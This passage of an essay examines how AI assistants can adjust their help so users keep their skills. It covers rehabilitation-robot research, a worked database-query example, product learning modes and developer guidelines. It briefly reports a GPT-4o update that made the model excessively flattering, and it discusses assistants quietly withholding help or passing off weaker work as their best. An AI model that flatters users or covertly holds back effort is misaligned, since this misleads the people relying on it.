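*Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) describes a system for robots that assist by talking. The system monitors a person doing an everyday task and sorts their need for help into five levels. At the lowest level, the person is working smoothly and the robot should not interrupt. At the next four levels, in order, the person hesitates, checks whether a step was right, looks for information alone, or turns to the robot for it. The system determines the level from speech and gaze. For instance, someone who looks back and forth between the task and the robot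 probably wants confirmation.

The robot offers four levels of help, which Wilson took from an occupational therapy manual: supportive remarks, indirect prompts, direct instructions and gestures. It plans the remaining steps of the task but hints only at the next one. A text assistant cannot see the user's eyes, but it can still treat "is this right?" as a smaller request than "what do I do now?" Wilson presents a design rather than a trial, and notes that researchers still need ways to measure whether it supports people's autonomy.

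Hints can give too little help. Students in Alsaiari and colleagues' 2025 experiment were least likely to revise their work after comments that only prompted them to reflect. If a hint produces no progress, the assistant should give a more detailed one.

#### Withdraw help faster than effort falls

This rule comes from an inequality that Emken and colleagues derived in 2007, and it is consistent with Wolbrecht and colleagues' 2008 results with patients. Neither team tested whether reducing help faster improved recovery, and in Rowe and colleagues' 2017 trial, patients who got more help did at least as well as those who got less. The closest evidence for mental skills is Renkl and colleagues' 2002 work on gradually removing steps from worked examples, which did not involve AI.

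Nobody has measured a forgetting factor for mental effort, so a designer can't yet check the inequality. A designer can, however, reduce the help a little after each good attempt and watch whether the person does less work too. Reducing help quickly might leave people stuck, but under the robot's rule, help increases again as soon as errors do.

#### Tolerate small errors

Emken and colleagues' tolerance band let the robot's help fall to zero when errors were small. People can also learn from small errors in mental work. The programmers without AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment probably learned to find bugs by fixing their own.

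But a small misunderstanding can become a habit, whereas a foot that swings a centimetre too high does no lasting damage. The assistant could leave alone errors the person will soon discover anyway, such as a typo that stops a program from running, and mention the others after the person has finished.

#### Step in fully where errors are dangerous

Emken and colleagues recommended robotic assistance for tasks with dangerous errors, and the method that Srivastava and colleagues tested reduced collisions on the racetrack.

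The counterargument comes from aviation, where a pilot may have to take over from a failed machine in the dangerous moments, and one who has never handled such a moment is badly prepared. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that operators may be unable to tell their own inputs from the machine's corrections. So an assistant should make it obvious when it steps in, and the person should get to practise the same situation somewhere safe, such as a simulator.

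#### Test unassisted ability at intervals

Both the Turkish trial and Li and colleagues' 2026 Othello study suggest that people can't reliably judge their own skill from assisted work. A test gives the person and the assistant a more reliable measure of that skill.

It is less clear whether testing preserves the skill, or how often people would need to be tested. Even in aviation, the FAA does not recommend a fixed amount of manual flying. Tests also take time, but turning the assistant off for an ordinary task can limit this to the extra minutes the task takes without help.

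#### Give beginners more help

In the movement experiments, guidance tended to help less skilled people. In a 2001 study by Kalyuga and colleagues, apprentices benefited from worked examples mainly at the start. The evidence on AI is harder to interpret. In a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues, trainees did well after learning with AI, but there were only three of them. Ghahramani reported in 2026 that stronger pupils gained most from Google's tutor.

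The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were experienced in Python but new to the code library, so an assistant would have to judge how new a person is to the task, not to the profession. More help for beginners should probably mean more examples and explanations, since a beginner who receives finished work may get no practice.

### An illustration: learning database queries

The following example shows how the rules could fit together. All its numbers are invented, and nobody has tested this assistant.

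Suppose an analyst at a retail company wants to learn to write database queries, which are instructions for retrieving data from tables, and uses an assistant that has five levels of help. The task is to list every customer with the total of their orders, but the analyst's query leaves out customers who have never ordered anything.

| Level | Help |
|---|---|
| 1 | Point to the line that needs another look |
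| 2 | Explain that this way of combining tables drops customers without orders |
| 3 | Show a complete example that uses different tables |
| 4 | Give the correct query with two gaps to fill in |
| 5 | Write the whole query and explain it |

The analyst always writes a query first. The assistant compares its results with those of its own query and counts the faults. It then offers help at the current level and goes up one level after each further attempt that fails. After the task, it sets the help for the next one:

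next *h* = 0.6 × last *h* + 0.5 × (faults in the first attempt − 1)

The level of help is *h* rounded to the nearest whole number, and it can't exceed 5. The fading factor is 0.6. The tolerance band is one fault, so the term in brackets counts as zero when the first attempt has at most one fault. The analyst is a beginner and so starts at *h* = 4. The assistant stays off for tasks 5 and 10, and the analyst knows this in advance.

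| Task | *h* | Help | Faults in the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | Level 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.40 | Level 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.14 | Level 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.48 | Level 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.59 | None (test) | 3 |
| 6 | 2.55 | Level 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.53 | Level 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.92 | Level 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.05 | Level 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.73 | None (test) | 1 |

After the first task, the calculation is 0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 4.40, so the help stays at level 4. By task 4 the analyst is making fewer faults and *h* is falling. On the first test the analyst makes three faults, doing slightly worse than on the task before it, so *h* stays almost steady at 2.55. With one fault instead of three, *h* would have dropped to 1.55.

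Task 8 requires a new kind of query that compares each month's sales with the previous month's. The analyst makes four faults, and the help increases again. After the second test, *h* falls to 1.04, so the next task would start with a level 1 hint.

The only fault in task 7 is dangerous. The analyst means to correct one customer's address but forgets the condition that selects that customer, so the command would overwrite every address in the table. The formula ignores a single fault, however serious, so a separate rule has to block the command and show the correct version, whatever the current level of help. The analyst can then run the faulty command on a copy of the table to see what it would have done.

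The fading factor matters as much here as it did on the treadmill. With a factor of 0.9 and the same first attempts, *h* would never fall below 4, and the assistant would write the whole query on at least five of the eight tasks with help. The band also matters, because without it an analyst who made one trivial fault in every query would settle at *h* = 1.25 (0.6 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25) and keep receiving hints indefinitely.

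Suppose that after a task without faults, the analyst typically spends 80% as long on the next first attempt. If time measures effort, effort falls by a fifth per task and help by two-fifths, so the inequality holds and 0.6 is low enough. But the analyst may also be getting faster through skill. The tests help to distinguish growing skill from falling effort, since it is a good sign if attempts get shorter while test results hold up. However, two tests on different queries are too few to be conclusive.

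Database queries are also a favourable case, because software can compare two sets of results. But the comparison is reliable only if the assistant's own query is correct. An assistant as unreliable as the open chatbot in the Turkish trial would count some correct queries as faulty.

### Learning modes in current products

Some products already include a setting meant for learning. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) mentions the Learning and Explanatory modes of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, and the Study Mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google's Gemini has a similar setting called Guided Learning.

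These modes give different levels of help. OpenAI's Study Mode, as released in 2025, answered with questions and hints, and students could turn it off mid-conversation. Claude Code's Learning mode left some pieces of the code for programmers to write. The Explanatory mode wrote all the code and added explanations, so it would count as level 5 in the database example. That isn't necessarily bad for learning. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the three people who asked for code and explanations together were among the better scorers on the quiz. But they had asked for the explanations, and someone who gets them automatically may not read them.

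Anthropic's post gives no figures for how many people turn these modes on or how much they learn. Pupils gained in Google's 2026 trial of Guided Learning, but their teachers had scheduled it into lessons. In Oreopoulos and Low's 2026 study, most pupils seldom opened a tutor on their own. A learning mode that people have to find and switch on may therefore reach mostly those who were already trying to learn.

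Programming tools may most need design rules that preserve skill. Anthropic expects products like Claude Code, which carry out whole programming jobs, to affect skills more than the chat assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did.

### What the developers' guidelines say about reliance

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says Claude should not encourage excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's interest. The test is whether the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence would be bad for them.

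This test is similar to the rule about asking people which skills they want to keep, except that Claude mostly has to infer the answer. By default, Claude does what the person asked, so a student who pastes in an algebra problem without mentioning next week's exam will probably get the solution.

OpenAI has changed its emphasis. Its *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant a tool to empower people, and aimed to maximise their autonomy and their ability to use it as they liked. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

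The older wording concerns what people are free to do with the tool, so an assistant that writes every query on request fully satisfies it. The newer wording could also cover what people can do without the tool, but it doesn't have to, because someone who directs a capable assistant is in a sense also acting for themselves. Newsroom America reports that the revision adds defaults on supporting human agency, though these are only starting points.

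Guidelines also describe developers' aims, which their models don't always meet. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues admit something similar about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, points to significant gaps. In one example, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the company's Spec prohibited. To find out whether a guideline on agency protects anyone's skills, researchers would have to compare how well people work unassisted after months of using models trained under different guidelines.

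### Who decides how much help to give

An assistant that withholds an answer for the user's own good overrides an adult's request. Liu and colleagues argue that an assistant should sometimes do this, because good collaborators know when not to help. They imagine a mentor whose student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems. Eventually the mentor stops solving them and talks to the student about what learning involves. But that student wanted a mentor, and someone who asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula may not want one.

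The new Model Spec aims for a middle way. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what people really want. The model may raise consequences that a person has overlooked, such as likely regret over an angry email. It shouldn't treat its guess about what the person would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Under the same rule, an assistant could mention that the analyst has now requested the same kind of query six times and offer to teach it. If the analyst declined, the assistant would write the query.

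Withholding help secretly is harder to defend than withholding it openly. Askell and colleagues want Claude to make clear when it is helping with only part of a task, and not to hand over weaker work while implying that it is its best. A tutor that gives hints would therefore have to be open about holding back the solution. Askell and colleagues also count it as a failure to lecture people or to be condescending about their ability to make their own decisions.

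Judging an assistant's help by what people would endorse on reflection has a weakness, because people often have bad information. The Turkish pupils with the open chatbot would presumably have endorsed using it, since they didn't know it was lowering their marks. Regular unassisted tests would give people better information and still leave the decision to them.

People also want different amounts of help at different times. Glessmer reported in 2026 that many of the chess players who had a help button later chose to train without tips. An assistant could let such people set their own limits, such as no complete solutions before the third attempt, and then enforce them. A limit that people set themselves is less paternalistic than one set by the developer, but they should still be able to lift it, perhaps after a delay.

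In schools and workplaces, someone other than the user often decides how much an AI assistant should help. Teachers already decide which aids pupils may use in an exam, and few people object. Employers can similarly justify limiting help when a job requires a skill, as airlines do for pilots. But a manager with a deadline may prefer the assistant to do everything, and the employee will bear much of the resulting loss of skill when looking for the next job.

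A designer can't avoid paternalism by always giving the full answer. Wilson notes that too much help can make people feel controlled and push them into choices they don't understand. Visually impaired people who helped to design a guide robot rejected the idea that it should approach anyone who seemed to need guidance, because they wanted to decide for themselves when to get help. An assistant that completes every sentence before the writer has thought of an ending also takes a decision away.

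### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Most people who once learned to work out square roots by hand have forgotten how, and calculators make the loss harmless. If AI is better than people at a task and is always available, practising that task may be a waste of time. This is a serious objection to preserving skills, and the answer to it depends on why the skill matters.

Some people value the skill itself and would still want to use it even if a machine were better. An amateur racing driver doesn't want a machine to win the race for them, and a pianist wouldn't be satisfied with hearing a recording instead of playing.

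Learning one skill may also help people learn another. Liu and colleagues chose fractions for their experiments partly because earlier research had found that children who struggle with them tend to have difficulty with mathematics later. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to be cautious about letting pupils skip the basics just because software can do them.

At work, people often need a skill to check the machine's work. Anthropic argues that programmers will still have to read AI-written code, understand its design and find its faults, but that remembering the exact syntax of commands will matter less. If so, Shen and Tamkin's result is worrying, because the largest gap was in finding faults.

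The argument that programmers should keep their skills so they can check an assistant's work weakens as AI improves. Once an assistant finds more faults than the programmer does, the programmer's check adds little. People would still have to decide what the program should do and whether the result is acceptable, but these decisions depend more on knowing the business or the patient than on knowing the code.

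The last reason is that machines can fail and leave a person to take over, which is why Srivastava and colleagues want shared control to preserve operators' skills. How much this matters can be put as a rough comparison. Practice is worthwhile if

cost of practice < chance of needing the skill × loss without it

with the right-hand side added up over all the situations in which the person might need it. Suppose it costs the analyst 20 hours a year to do some queries unassisted. The assistant is unavailable twice a year, and each time an analyst without the skill would lose 5 hours, which makes 10. There is also a 50% chance each year that a skilled analyst would catch a wrong report that would otherwise take 40 hours to put right, which adds another 20. The expected benefit is 30 hours, so the practice pays.

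If a better assistant cuts the chance of such a mistake to 10%, the second figure falls to 4 hours and the total to 14. The analyst should then stop practising, at least for this reason. An airline pilot is also unlikely to need the skill, but lacking it could kill hundreds of people, so the same comparison can favour practice even when the automation is very reliable.

The comparison leaves out how hard the skill would be to recover. If lapsed skills come back quickly, as the Bjorks' theory implies, going without practice is less risky for someone who has mastered the skill than for someone who never learned it.

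The risk also grows when many people make the same choice. One analyst who can't write queries can ask a colleague, but that won't help if all the colleagues learned with the same assistant. Askell and colleagues want Claude to encourage independent thinking for a related reason. It talks with so many people at once that it could influence society far more than any individual could. A person deciding whether to keep a skill has little reason to consider this shared risk, so schools, professions and regulators may have to preserve some skills that few individuals would choose to practise.
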